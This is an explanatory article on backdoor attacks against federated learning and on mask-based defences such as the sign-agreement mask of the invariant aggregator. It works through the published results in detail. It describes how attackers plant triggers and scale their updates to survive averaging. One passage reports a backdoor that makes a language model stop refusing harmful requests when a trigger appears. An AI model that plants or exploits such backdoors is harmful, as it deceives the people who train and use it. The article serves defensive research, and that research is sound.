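# Gradient masks against backdoors in federated learning

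## Federated learning, backdoors and masks on client updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners. For example, phones can jointly train a keyboard's next-word predictor without sharing messages, and banks can jointly train a fraud detector without sharing transactions. Each participant, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A central server combines the changes from all clients.

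Because the server never sees the data, it cannot check what a client trained on. A malicious client can train its copy of the model to misbehave on inputs the attacker chooses, then send in the result as an ordinary update. Researchers call this planted behaviour a backdoor. Some defences multiply the clients' updates, weight by weight, by a mask of zeros and ones that leaves the weights suspected of carrying a backdoor unchanged. In some designs the mask also deletes suspect weights from the finished model.

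### One round of training

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "federated learning" and its standard procedure, Federated Averaging (FedAvg). In each round, the server sends the current weights to a random subset of clients. Each client trains the model as usual on its own data, often for several passes, and uploads the result. The server averages these results, weighting each by the client's number of training examples, and starts the next round from the average.

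Write w for the current weights, wᵢ for the weights that client i arrives at, nᵢ for its number of training examples and n for the total over all clients in the round. The client update is Δᵢ = wᵢ − w, and FedAvg sets

new w = w + Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) · Δᵢ

An update has one entry for every weight in the model, so even a modest image classifier's update has millions of entries. A coordinate is a single weight or its entry in an update. Many papers define the update with the opposite sign, w − wᵢ, and call it a gradient or pseudo-gradient, because the server subtracts it as ordinary training subtracts a gradient. Masks work the same way with either sign.

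Experiments on attacks often drop the weighting by dataset size nᵢ. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a suite for testing federated backdoor attacks and defences under common conditions, gives every client in a round the same weight. Otherwise, a malicious client could gain more influence by claiming to have an enormous dataset.

Real clients hold uneven data, called non-IID data (for "not independent and identically distributed"). The data on one person's phone reflects that person's habits rather than the population's. McMahan and colleagues note that if the training examples were distributed among clients at random, each client's loss would on average equal the loss over everyone's data, but with uneven data it can be an arbitrarily bad approximation. This is the main difficulty for a defender, because honest updates already differ so much from one another that an unusual update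 is poor evidence of malice.

Researchers usually imitate uneven data by splitting a public dataset among simulated clients in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. Its parameter, written β here, controls how uneven the split is. A large β gives every client roughly the same mix of classes, while a small β leaves many clients with little more than one or two classes. Dao and colleagues use a β of 0.5 and list earlier work that used 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. These differences are one reason results from different papers can rarely be compared directly.

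### What a backdoor does, and how to measure it

*Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks* (Wang, Koyejo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a phishing filter. The filter receives each email as 45 numbers, the 38th of which is a reputation score that is zero for most emails. The attackers set this score to 0.2 in some of their emails, label those emails "not phishing" and train on them. The 0.2 is the trigger, the pattern that activates the backdoor. Phishing emails rarely have this value, so honest clients have almost no examples that would correct the model. Once the attack has worked, the filter lets through phishing emails with a score of 0.2.

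Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns the attacker's label. When attackers controlled 20% of the clients and the server used plain FedAvg, the phishing filter reached 99.9% on both measures. A filter trained without attackers had the same main-task accuracy but an ASR of zero, so accuracy alone did not reveal the backdoor.

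A defence needs both a low ASR and high main-task accuracy, since it is easy to achieve one without the other. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Wang and colleagues tried an older rule called sign-SGD, under which clients only vote on whether each weight should go up or down. The ASR fell to zero, but main-task accuracy fell to 30.1%, against 67.9% for FedAvg. The right baseline for the ASR is sometimes above zero. On a task of judging the sentiment of tweets, a model that nobody had attacked still gave the attacker's label to 9.5% of the backdoor inputs by mistake.

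A backdoor trigger can be a natural feature of the scene in an image. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes these semantic triggers from pixel patterns, which someone has to add to the image when using the backdoor. The paper's image classifier could learn to label every car with a racing stripe as a bird, and the attacker would not have to modify any images after training.

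Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that a lone attacker can overcome the diluting effect of averaging by scaling up its update, a method they call model replacement. Suppose ten clients take part in a round with equal weight. The attacker trains a backdoored model and multiplies its update by ten before sending it. The server divides by ten when it averages the updates, so the attacker's full change survives. If the shared model has nearly finished training, the honest updates are small and largely cancel, so the new shared model is close to the attacker's. In their 2018 experiments, one attacker selected in one round brought accuracy on the backdoor task to 100%. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 malicious ones were enough for 50% backdoor accuracy, while an attack that only tampered with training data needed 400.

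Attackers can also send moderate backdoored updates over many rounds. Model replacement is powerful, but *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes it as less realistic in practical systems than this gradual approach. However, when only one client attacks, later training by honest clients may gradually overwrite the backdoor.

### What the attacker and the server can do

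Most work on these defences uses the same threat model. Malicious clients are a minority; Wang and colleagues assume fewer than half, and attackers control 10% or 20% of clients in their experiments. Attackers may cooperate, but they cannot alter honest clients' training or the server's rule for combining updates. The server is trustworthy and can read each client's update but not its data. Dao and colleagues add that the server should not hold a clean validation set either. They criticise defences that assume one without saying so, because collecting such data fits poorly with the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect.

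Within those limits attackers vary in strength. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Lockdown*, a defence built on masks, sort them into three levels:

| Attacker | Chooses its own training data | Alters its own local training | Knows honest clients' updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | yes | no | no |
| Medium | yes | yes | no |
| Strong | yes | yes | yes |

The weak attacker is realistic where secure hardware forces every client to run the prescribed program. Most papers assume the medium attacker, which can do anything on its own device, including the multiplication by ten described above. The strong attacker needs information that an ordinary participant would not have.

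The table does not show whether the attacker knows which defence it faces, which matters at least as much. In Dao and colleagues' setting, the attacker does not know the server's rule for combining updates, whereas an adaptive attacker knows the rule and shapes its updates accordingly. A low ASR against any attacker in the table is therefore weaker evidence than it looks if that attacker is unaware of the defence.

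### Masks, and where they act

A mask m is a vector of zeros and ones with one entry per coordinate. Applying it means multiplying entry by entry, written ⊙. If an update is Δ = (0.30, −0.10, 0.05) and the mask is (1, 0, 1), then m ⊙ Δ = (0.30, 0, 0.05), and the second weight does not change. Multiplying the model itself by a mask has a harsher effect, because a zero then erases the weight's value, including anything learned from honest training.

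The defender can place the mask at three points in the round.

- **Inside local training.** Each step of the client's training becomes wᵢ ← wᵢ − η · mᵢ ⊙ gᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient on a sample of its data and η the step size. The client learns its task using only the weights that its mask allows.
- **On each upload.** The server computes w + (1/M) Σᵢ mᵢ ⊙ Δᵢ over M clients. Every client can have a different mask.
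- **On the aggregate.** The server first combines the updates into a single vector and then masks that vector, so that one mask covers everybody.

Huang and colleagues apply masks during local training, to the uploads and, after the last round, to the finished model. Masking local training is not enough on its own, because a medium attacker can run any code on its own device and ignore the mask, so the server has to enforce the restriction when the update arrives. Wang and colleagues mask only the aggregate, which requires no changes on the clients. *SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) also masks only the aggregate, and its server changes only the k coordinates where the combined update is largest.

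The older alternative is to judge whole clients. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that no linear combination of the updates, including any plain average, tolerates even one client that can send arbitrary values. The paper instead proposed Krum, which scores each update by its distance to others, rules out those far from the majority and, as *PIRATE* (2019) describes it, keeps a single one. A variant called Multi-Krum keeps several and averages them.

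When clients' data is uneven, discarding updates far from the majority can also discard those of honest clients with unusual data. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, Krum cut main-task accuracy to 14.0%, and the backdoor still worked on 27.5% of triggered images. Multi-Krum had a higher accuracy of 54.1%, but its ASR was 92.3%, worse than the 71.7% under FedAvg with no defence. Presumably the attackers' updates looked typical enough to be selected, and were then averaged with fewer honest ones. With a mask, the server doesn't have to accept or reject a whole update. It can refuse a client's change to one weight and accept its changes to the rest, but honest changes to a masked weight are lost too.

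The server doesn't know the trigger and usually has no data to apply it to, so every mask relies on some indirect sign that a weight is suspect. With both, choosing the mask would be fairly easy, because the server could run the model on inputs with and without the trigger and look for the weights that made the difference. Wang and colleagues look for weights that different clients' updates push in opposite directions. Huang and colleagues look for weights that are useful for only a few clients' data. Panda and colleagues keep only the largest changes in the combined update, reasoning that attackers usually need to move different coordinates from the honest majority. By all three signs, something true that only a few honest clients have had the chance to learn can look much like a backdoor.

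### Two other things called masking

A gradient mask against backdoors limits which weights training may change, without hiding gradients from anyone. In the wider literature on attacks, "gradient masking" usually refers to a flaw in defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a trained model. Attackers find these alterations by following the model's gradient, so a defence that leaves the model without usable gradients appears to work. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven relied on this effect, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partially. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still lists gradient masking among the most common reasons why a defence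 looks effective and then fails.

Secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique for keeping individual updates private, also uses masks, but these are made of random numbers. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) describes a protocol in which each pair of users agrees on a random vector, which one user adds to its update and the other subtracts. As *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) explains, a masked update on its own is indistinguishable from random noise, but the masks cancel exactly when all users' updates are summed. The server obtains only the total, which is a problem for any defence that has to inspect individual updates.

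### Kinds of guarantee

Most evidence about these defences comes from experiments, but there are also proofs, and they concern four different things.

For a single weight, Wang and colleagues give a minimum probability that the combined update moves it towards values that suit honest clients, and a maximum probability that it moves towards the attacker's. They also prove a form of convergence, meaning that after enough rounds the model has at least a stated probability of being within a stated distance of one that suits honest clients. Panda and colleagues give a certified radius, which is an upper limit on the distance between the model trained under attack and the one that the same training would have produced without it, given a cap on what the attacker can add in each round.

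*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) guarantees that the predicted label for a particular test input would stay the same as long as the attackers' changes to their training data stayed below a certain magnitude. The server limits the size of the model's weights and adds random noise in each round, and at the end it takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the finished model. It does not use a mask. The proof assumes that all the attackers attack in the same round.

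Of the four, only the guarantee on predictions establishes which label an input will get. Panda and colleagues point out that a small certified radius makes the attacked and unattacked models likely to agree on an input. It does not guarantee agreement, however, and an attacker may need to change only a few weights.

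## How few weights a backdoor needs, and why they are hard to find

A mask can remove a backdoor with little harm to the main task only if the backdoor depends on a small set of weights that matter little to that task (the trigger-specific weights) and the server can tell them from the rest. There is fairly good evidence for the first condition, at least in image classifiers. The second is harder to meet, and how hard depends on whether the server looks for these weights during training or afterwards.

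### A thousand weights out of eleven million

Wang and colleagues compared one update from a malicious client with one from an honest client. Each had 11,689,512 entries, the number of parameters in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. In the malicious update, only 747 entries, about one in 15,600, were larger than 0.01 in absolute value.

That count is weak evidence on its own because the paper gives no such count for the honest update, which may have had just as few large entries. Stronger evidence comes from a second step, in which the researchers kept the 1,000 largest entries of the malicious update and overwrote all the others with the honest client's values. This slowed the attack's progress, measured by the model's loss on backdoor inputs, by only 3.85%. Keeping fewer than one entry in 11,000 therefore preserved about 96% of the full update's progress.

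The test covered a single pair of updates. Over many rounds, the largest entries may fall on different weights, so a finished backdoor could depend on more than 1,000 weights. The researchers could also copy the honest client's exact values, which only the strong attacker would have.

The substitution raised the cosine similarity between the two updates to 0.983, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. The angle between them was then about 11 degrees, and updates from two honest clients with uneven data could easily differ by more.

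Defences that compare whole updates fail here because they add up differences over every coordinate. Suppose two honest updates typically differ by 0.001 per coordinate. Over 11.7 million coordinates, the squared distance between them is about 11.7. If an attacker copies one honest update and shifts 1,000 entries by 0.05 each, the squared distance from that update is only 2.5. The squared distance from the other honest updates is about 14, only slightly more than the 11.7 between honest updates, so a distance-based rule such as Krum has little basis for rejecting the malicious one.

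Wang and colleagues found that malicious updates received high similarity scores in practice. On CIFAR-10, a version of Multi-Krum that selects updates by cosine similarity had an attack success rate of 82.1%, higher than FedAvg's with no defence. A similarity score covers the whole update, where the 1,000 altered entries are far outnumbered by millions of ordinary ones. A rule that examines each coordinate separately avoids this problem.

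### Flat loss landscapes

Examining single coordinates does not solve the problem that the weights the attacker targets may barely affect honest clients' loss, the error that training reduces. Researchers often picture the loss as a landscape, where each setting of the weights is a location and the loss is its height. The gradient measures the slope, so honest training produces only small updates where the landscape is flat.

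Wang and colleagues define flatness around a minimum w*, a setting of the weights where a client's loss is lowest. A γ-flat region is a path-connected set of settings that includes w* and in which

‖E[g_V]‖ ≤ γ

Here g_V is the part of the gradient in a chosen subspace V, such as a subset of the coordinates. E is the average over the client's data. "Path-connected" means that one can move between any two settings in the set without leaving it. A smaller γ means a flatter region. Because the definition refers to a subspace, a landscape can be flat along some weights and steep along others.

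For example, suppose nine honest clients want to raise a weight and one attacker wants to lower it by 0.01. With equal weighting, the sum of their updates is:

- steep coordinate: 9 × 0.100 − 0.010 = +0.890
- flat coordinate: 9 × 0.001 − 0.010 = −0.001

The attacker's push is the same in both cases, but on the flat coordinate it determines the update's direction. In general, to guarantee this, an attacker needs an entry of about γ times the ratio of the honest clients' data to its own, so the required push shrinks in proportion to γ.

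Flatness also explains why an attacker can imitate an honest client while barely weakening the backdoor. If the attacker's own loss is γ′-flat along the coordinates it doesn't need, and the honest update there is no larger than γ, then copying the honest values raises the loss on backdoor inputs by at most γγ′. If γ and γ′ are both 0.01, the increase is at most 0.0001.

A flat loss landscape usually makes training easier, and network designs such as ResNet flatten it with shortcuts between layers. Research on attacks has found that backdoors are harder to stop when honest clients almost never encounter the backdoor inputs. Wang and colleagues plotted the loss landscape when these inputs had a 0%, 15% or 30% chance of appearing in honest data, and it was flattest at 0%. At 0%, as with the phishing filter, honest data contains nothing that would correct the backdoor.

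A trusted reference doesn't solve the problem. In FLTrust, a defence that the same paper analyses, the server computes a reference update from a small clean dataset. It rescales every client's update to the same length and weights it by its cosine similarity to the reference. Suppose an update has two coordinates and the honest update, which equals the reference, is (0.20, 0.98). A malicious update of (−0.63, 0.77) is close to the reference on the second coordinate, so its similarity is 0.63. On the first coordinate it contributes −0.40 against the honest +0.20, and the model moves in the attacker's direction. Wang and colleagues show that such an update exists whenever the honest value on the attacked coordinate is below about 31% of the update's length. In their CIFAR-10 test, the ASR under FLTrust was 57.4%.

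Looking at coordinates one at a time is not sufficient either. The coordinate-by-coordinate median takes the middle value among the clients, but each client estimates its gradient from a sample of its data, so a true value close to zero can easily come out with the wrong sign. With two attackers among seven clients, two such errors among the five honest clients are enough to give the median the attackers' sign.

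### Poison-coupling

Huang and colleagues found that the simplest defence, training as usual and then deleting the few weights a backdoor needs, worked badly in federated learning. They trained two ResNet-9 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, one centrally, on a single pool of data, and the other with FedAvg. They gave both the same kind of backdoor by adding a fixed pixel pattern to some of the training images.

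They then pruned both models with CLP, a method that needs no data. Each layer of such a network consists of channels, and each channel's output comes from one filter, a small block of weights. CLP uses the weights to estimate how strongly each channel can react to a small change in its input, and deletes channels with suspicious values. It identified the backdoor far more effectively in the centrally trained model than in the federated one. On the federated model, the ASR fell to about 30% only with heavy pruning, which also lowered main-task accuracy by about 35 percentage points.

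The channels of the federated model all had similar reaction strengths, and the L2 norms of their weights (the square root of the sum of squares) were also similar. Huang and colleagues use the term poison-coupling for this lack of a substantial statistical difference between backdoor and benign weights. They do not establish why federated training has this effect. Presumably, repeated averaging with honest updates smooths away the extreme values that central training leaves. The experiment covers only one network, one attack and one pruning method.

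Xu, Zhang and Hu (2024) later applied the idea to individual clients' models in *Identify Backdoored Model in Federated Learning via Individual Unlearning*. They argue that a malicious client's update resembles an honest one by the usual statistics because the client trains for the main task and the backdoor together. They divide a backdoored model's weights into those for the main task and those for the backdoor. The two sets can overlap, and deleting a shared weight damages both tasks.

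However, weights that look alike can still behave differently. Xu and colleagues report that backdoor weights are much less active on clean inputs. They tested this with six clients, two of them malicious, by training each client's model to get worse on clean data. Loss rose much further for the malicious clients' models than for the honest clients' models, on both CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100. The test identifies malicious clients but not which weights to mask, and the server needs clean data resembling the clients' own.

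### Pruning with the clients' help

Earlier work had tried to use this difference in activity to prune neurons. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, asked clients which neurons in the last convolutional layer were least active on their own data. In one version each client ranked the neurons, and in another it voted to keep or remove each one. The server then removed neurons in the resulting order until accuracy began to drop.

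Wu and colleagues tested 18 backdoors on the MNIST handwritten digits, each of which made the model misread one digit as another. Ranking brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 10% in 5 cases, and voting did so in 7. In all the others the ASR stayed above 97%. With a backdoor that made the model read 9 as 5, the attack still worked 99.9% of the time after the server removed 39 of the 50 neurons. Wu and colleagues attribute this to neurons that serve both the backdoor and ordinary digits.

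They also tried setting unusually large positive or negative weights in that layer to zero. In a small network with 8 neurons in its first convolutional layer and 16 in its second, zeroing between 18 and 38 weights was alone enough to cut the average ASR from over 99% to 3.2%, with almost no loss of accuracy. In a larger network, with 20 and 50 neurons, it did not lower the ASR. The researchers suggest that a backdoor with many spare neurons doesn't need extreme weights, because its neurons can "dominate through numbers".

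Combining the two methods worked much better. With some further training after the neurons were removed, the average ASR on MNIST fell from 99.7% to 4.7%, and accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.9%. On CIFAR-10, with a different network and attack from those Huang and colleagues used, the ASR fell by more than 70% on average, while accuracy fell by less than 2%. Pruning after training can therefore help, but it seems to need information about how the neurons behave on honest data. The weights alone do not provide this information, and malicious clients can lie when the server asks for it.

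How concentrated a backdoor is may also depend on what it does. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) pruned backdoored language models trained without federated learning and measured their general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test. One backdoor made a model stop refusing harmful requests when the trigger appeared, and another made its answers strongly negative in tone.

| Backdoor | ASR before pruning | ASR after 50% structured pruning | MMLU after pruning |
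|---|---|---|---|
| Stops refusals | about 21% | about 7–10% | 0.43–0.45 |
| Negative tone | 46% | about 26% | about 0.44 |

Structured pruning removes whole components, here attention heads or MLP layers. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the refusal backdoor is more concentrated than general ability and that the tone backdoor is not. The two backdoors differ only modestly at 50% pruning, which weakened both by a larger proportion than it lowered the MMLU score, initially about 0.58. The difference is much clearer at 90%, where MMLU fell to the level of guessing while the tone backdoor's attack success rate rose to between 61% and 81%. A mask covering only a few weights may not be enough to stop a backdoor like the tone one.

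### Why timing matters

The 1,000-weight result and poison-coupling are compatible because Wang and colleagues examined the changes one client made to individual weights in one round, while Huang and colleagues examined whole channels after training had finished.

A finished weight is its starting value plus the changes from every round, so it does not show who contributed those changes. If a weight starts at zero and ends at 0.30, honest clients may have contributed all of it, or they may have contributed 0.22 and attackers 0.08. Statistics for a whole channel are even less informative, because a few altered weights among hundreds or thousands barely affect its norm. During training, the server can still identify which client pushed which weight, and in which direction. This is a reason to apply masks during training, or at least to collect the information needed to decide which weights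 to remove later.

Huang and colleagues found some direct evidence in models they trained with their defence, Lockdown, which confines each client to part of the model. In a ResNet-9, the 86th filter in the last convolutional layer had its strongest connection to the output for "horse", the label the attackers had chosen. The filter's weights appeared in an attacker's part of the model but not in the parts used by honest clients. In a small network trained on MNIST, the trigger, a plus sign, was visible in the first-layer weights of a malicious client's part but not in those of an honest client's part. Each example comes from a single trained model, so it is unclear how often the attackers' and honest clients' weights differ this clearly.

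## Zeroing weights on which clients disagree: the sign-agreement mask

The simplest way for a server to use the separate updates it receives in each round is to count their signs. For each weight, the server counts how many updates would raise it and how many would lower it, and leaves the weight unchanged unless one side has a clear majority. Each client gets one vote regardless of the size of its update, so an attacker cannot win the vote by sending a larger number.

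Wang and colleagues based their 2024 defence, the invariant aggregator, on this rule. They combined the mask with an older method, the trimmed mean, because neither was enough alone.

### Where the mask comes from

Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, designed the mask to stop models from learning shortcuts, with no attacker in mind. They give the example of two second-hand books of chess puzzles. Their previous owners wrote in the solutions, one with red arrows and the other by hand. A learner can solve every puzzle in both books by following the arrows and the handwriting, but only someone who has learned to play chess can solve the puzzles in a new book.

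Ordinary training averages the gradients from all the data, so a change that helps with only one source of data still goes through at a reduced size. Parascandolo and colleagues compared this to a logical OR. They wanted a logical AND, which would allow only changes that help with every source. A geometric mean would behave roughly like this, but it is undefined when the signs differ, and a single zero gradient blocks any change to that coordinate. Their AND-mask therefore keeps the ordinary average but sets it to zero wherever too few sources agree on the sign.

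One experiment by Parascandolo and colleagues is close to the backdoor problem. They gave 25% of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels and treated every image as a separate source. A network trained in the usual way memorised the wrong labels. With the mask, the network mostly predicted the correct class for the mislabelled images, and its test accuracy improved slowly but steadily. Random errors are easier to handle than a backdoor, because they conflict with one another, while attackers all push the model in the same direction. Parascandolo and colleagues thought the AND-mask "unlikely to be a practical algorithm for all applications".

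In federated learning, each client is a natural source of data. *Gradient Masked Federated Optimization* (2021) applied the AND-mask to client updates to get models that generalise better. *Gradient Masked Averaging for Federated Learning* (2022) had the same aim, but found that zeroing coordinates slowed training too much and switched to a soft mask. In the formula given in *Employing Federated Learning for Training Autonomous HVAC Systems* (2024), the soft mask leaves a coordinate unchanged if agreement reaches the threshold and otherwise multiplies it by the agreement score. This makes sense when clients disagree for innocent reasons, but it is much weaker against a backdoor, because a coordinate with an agreement of 0.2 still moves a fifth of the distance the attacker wants.

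### The rule

Write Δᵢₖ for client i's entry at coordinate k, and N for the number of clients in the round. The sign agreement is

aₖ = | (1/N) Σᵢ sign(Δᵢₖ) |

where the sign is +1 for a positive entry, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. Agreement is 1 if all clients push the same way and 0 if they split evenly. The server then takes three steps:

1. Set mₖ = 1 if aₖ > τ, and mₖ = 0 otherwise, where τ is the masking threshold.
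2. Compute the trimmed mean tₖ of the clients' entries at each coordinate. To do this, sort the N entries, drop the αN lowest and the αN highest (rounding αN up), and average the rest. The share α is the trim level.
3. Return m ⊙ t, which the server adds to the current weights.

Wang and colleagues' printed algorithm leaves out the division by N, although their text includes it. Without the division, a threshold of 0.2 would mask only the coordinates on which clients split exactly evenly.

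With 20 clients, a 12–8 split in sign gives an agreement of 0.2, so at least 13 clients must share a sign to exceed a threshold of τ = 0.2. To exceed τ = 0.6, at least 17 must.

The difference matters most for weights that have little effect on honest clients' losses. Suppose 4 attackers push such a weight up, and the signs from the 16 honest clients are as random as coin flips. At τ = 0.2, the attackers need at least 9 of the 16 honest signs to match theirs, which happens about 40% of the time. At τ = 0.6, they need at least 13, which happens about 1% of the time.

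A high threshold lets attackers block updates that all the honest clients agree on. If all 16 honest clients send updates that raise a weight and the 4 attackers send updates that lower it, agreement is exactly 0.6, and a threshold of 0.6 masks the weight. A backdoor attacker gains little from this, but an attacker who wanted to sabotage training could use it.

Wang and colleagues suggest starting with τ equal to the share of malicious clients and raising it if the model needs more protection. A real server would struggle to tell whether it does, because it cannot measure the ASR without knowing the trigger. On CIFAR-10, at least, a wide range of values for τ and α worked, and so did rounds with as few as 10 clients.

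### An example with five clients

Suppose there are five clients, the last of them malicious, with α = 0.2 and τ = 0.5. For each weight, the server drops the largest and smallest values and averages the other three. A weight passes the mask if at least four clients agree on its sign.

| Weight | Honest entries | Attacker's entry | Plain average | Sign agreement | Trimmed mean | Final change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
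| A | 0.10, 0.12, 0.09, 0.11 | −1.0 | −0.116 | 0.6 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| B | 0.01, −0.01, 0.02, −0.02 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.2 | 0.007 | 0 |
| C | 0.30, −0.01, −0.02, 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.060 | 0.2 | 0.007 | 0 |

On weight A, all the honest clients agree, but the attacker's entry is large enough to make the plain average negative. The weight passes the mask because four of the five signs agree, so a plain average after the mask would still move it in the attacker's direction. Trimming drops the attacker's −1.0 along with the 0.12, and the weight moves by 0.10 in the honest clients' direction.

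On weight B, the honest entries cancel out and the attacker wants to raise the weight. Trimming removes the attacker's 0.5 but also removes −0.02 from the other end, which leaves −0.01, 0.01 and 0.02. Their average is positive, so the weight still rises. The step is about 0.007 instead of 0.1, but if this happened in each of 300 rounds, the weight would rise by 2. The mask prevents this by zeroing the update, because the clients split three to two on its sign.

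Weight C shows how the mask can discard a useful update. One honest client has data that the others don't, and its update would raise the weight by 0.30. The other honest clients and the attacker send updates close to zero. The mask zeroes the update to this weight, so the client's contribution is lost. Trimming alone would also have removed nearly all of it.

Weights B and C have the same five values except for the size of the largest entry. A server that has only these numbers can't determine whether the largest entry comes from an attacker or from an honest client with unusual data, whatever the choice of τ or α.

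### Results against the edge-case attack

Wang and colleagues tested the invariant aggregator on classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, judging the sentiment of tweets, and filtering phishing emails. They mainly used the edge-case attack, which uses backdoor inputs that honest clients almost never have, such as aeroplanes of an unusual colour.

Each task had 100 clients. The server sampled 20 of them per round, or 15 for Twitter because of limited hardware memory. Attackers controlled 20% of clients for CIFAR-10 and phishing, and 10% for Twitter. They attacked throughout training, which lasted 300 rounds for CIFAR-10 and Twitter and 20 for phishing. The trim level was 0.25 for all three tasks, and the masking threshold was 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and 0.6 for the other two.

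The comparison included FLTrust, which relies on a trusted reference update, and the trigger-reconstruction defence from *FLIP* (Zhang et al., 2023). The table gives main-task accuracy followed by ASR, both in percent and averaged over three runs.

| Server's rule | CIFAR-10 | Twitter | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 67.9 / 71.7 | 72.2 / 44.0 | 99.9 / 99.9 |
| Mask alone | 67.2 / 65.5 | 65.2 / 49.3 | 99.9 / 99.9 |
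| Trimmed mean alone | 68.7 / 51.2 | 72.8 / 64.0 | 99.9 / 99.9 |
| Invariant aggregator | 67.7 / 0.1 | 68.7 / 29.6 | 99.9 / 0.0 |
| FLTrust | 67.1 / 57.4 | 69.1 / 47.3 | 99.9 / 33.3 |
| FLIP | 66.7 / 25.0 | not tested | 99.9 / 0.0 |

On CIFAR-10 and phishing, the invariant aggregator stopped the attack almost completely, with little or no loss of accuracy compared with FedAvg. On the phishing task, the attack worked 99.9% of the time when the aggregator used only the mask or only trimming, but never when it used both. This fits the example above, where an attacker can beat the mask with large values and can beat trimming on weights where the honest clients are divided.

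Combining trimming with Multi-Krum, which selects whole updates, worked less well. Wang and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 60.7% on CIFAR-10, higher than with trimming alone.

They also tried a mask that kept a coordinate only if the average of the clients' entries was large relative to their variance. With trimming, this brought the ASR on CIFAR-10 to zero, but accuracy fell to 55.4%. This mask can remove useful updates because honest clients often agree on the direction of a change but differ widely on the amount. If four clients send 0.01, 0.02, 0.30 and 0.50, the variance is high, but all four would raise the weight, so a mask that counts signs keeps it.

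FLIP matched the invariant aggregator on phishing but not on CIFAR-10, where its rate of 25.0% was still less than half of FLTrust's. Wang and colleagues argue that a trigger is harder to reconstruct when it has no fixed shape or position, as with the colour of an aeroplane. The phishing trigger, by contrast, is one fixed value of one feature.

The defence worked much less well on Twitter, where it left roughly 20 points of the attack's effect in place above the no-attack baseline of 9.5%. Trimming alone made the attack more successful than it was under FedAvg. Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that few features are useful to all clients because sentiment depends on whole sentences, whereas the shape of an object means the same thing in everyone's photographs.

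Wang and colleagues also describe the Twitter result as a 41.7% reduction in the ASR, but their table shows a fall from 44.0% to 29.6%, which is 14.4 points, or about 33%. Another version of the paper explains that the 41.7% is a reduction in the increase caused by the attack. The attack raised the ASR by 34.5 points, from 9.5% to 44.0%, and the defence removed 14.4 of those points.

### What the mask costs in accuracy

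Wang and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 1.2 percentage points. This averages the gaps between FedAvg and the invariant aggregator in the table: 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, 3.5 on Twitter and none on phishing.

However, both methods were under attack in that comparison, and the attack lowers FedAvg's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the unattacked model reached 71.8%, against 67.9% for FedAvg under attack. Other results in the same paper let us work out how the defence affects accuracy when nobody attacks, which is presumably the usual situation.

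| No attackers | CIFAR-10 | Twitter | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71.8 | 73.1 | 99.9 |
| Invariant aggregator | 68.5 | 69.1 | 99.9 |
| Loss in points | 3.3 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

The average loss is 2.4 points, twice the headline figure. The "no defence" row presumably uses FedAvg, though the paper does not name the server's rule. In a separate set of runs without attackers, the invariant aggregator scores 68.7% on CIFAR-10, which would make the loss there 3.1 points.

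On Twitter, most of the loss in accuracy seems to come from the mask. Under attack, trimming alone had an accuracy of 72.8%, slightly above FedAvg's, while the mask alone had 65.2%. The threshold was strict, since at τ = 0.6 at least 13 of the 15 clients have to agree on the sign of a weight's update before the weight can change.

Stopping a backdoor may justify losing a few points of average accuracy, but the average doesn't show how the loss is distributed across clients. If weight C is typical, the losses fall mainly on clients with unusual data, and for them the model could get worse by much more than 3 points. Wang and colleagues report accuracy only over the whole test set, so their results can't show whether this happens.

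The CIFAR-10 models were also not very accurate to begin with. In *Defending the Edge* (2025), which tests a different defence, an undefended model reached 87.9% on CIFAR-10 under attack, with data split at a β of 0.5. The mask might reduce accuracy by a different amount in a model trained to that accuracy.

### Attackers who cooperate or adapt

Wang and colleagues tried several other attacks. In the distributed attack, each attacker trains on only part of the trigger. In the colluding attack, which they took from Panda and colleagues, attackers coordinate their updates. They also designed an adaptive attack in which malicious clients know which coordinates the mask will leave open and scale up their entries there, so that masking doesn't reduce the overall size of their updates.

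| Attack on the invariant aggregator | CIFAR-10 ASR | Twitter ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-case | 0.1 | 29.6 |
| Distributed | 0.1 | not tested |
| Edge-case, colluding | 2.1 | 32.4 |
| Edge-case, adaptive | 1.3 | 33.1 |
| Edge-case, colluding and adaptive | 4.9 | 33.5 |

On the phishing task, the ASR stayed at zero under every attack. On CIFAR-10, the strongest combination reached 4.9%, and accuracy fell by only one point, to 66.7%. The other defences did far worse. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust's ASR was 58.0% under the colluding attack and 54.3% under the adaptive attack, while FLIP's was 27.1% and 23.6%.

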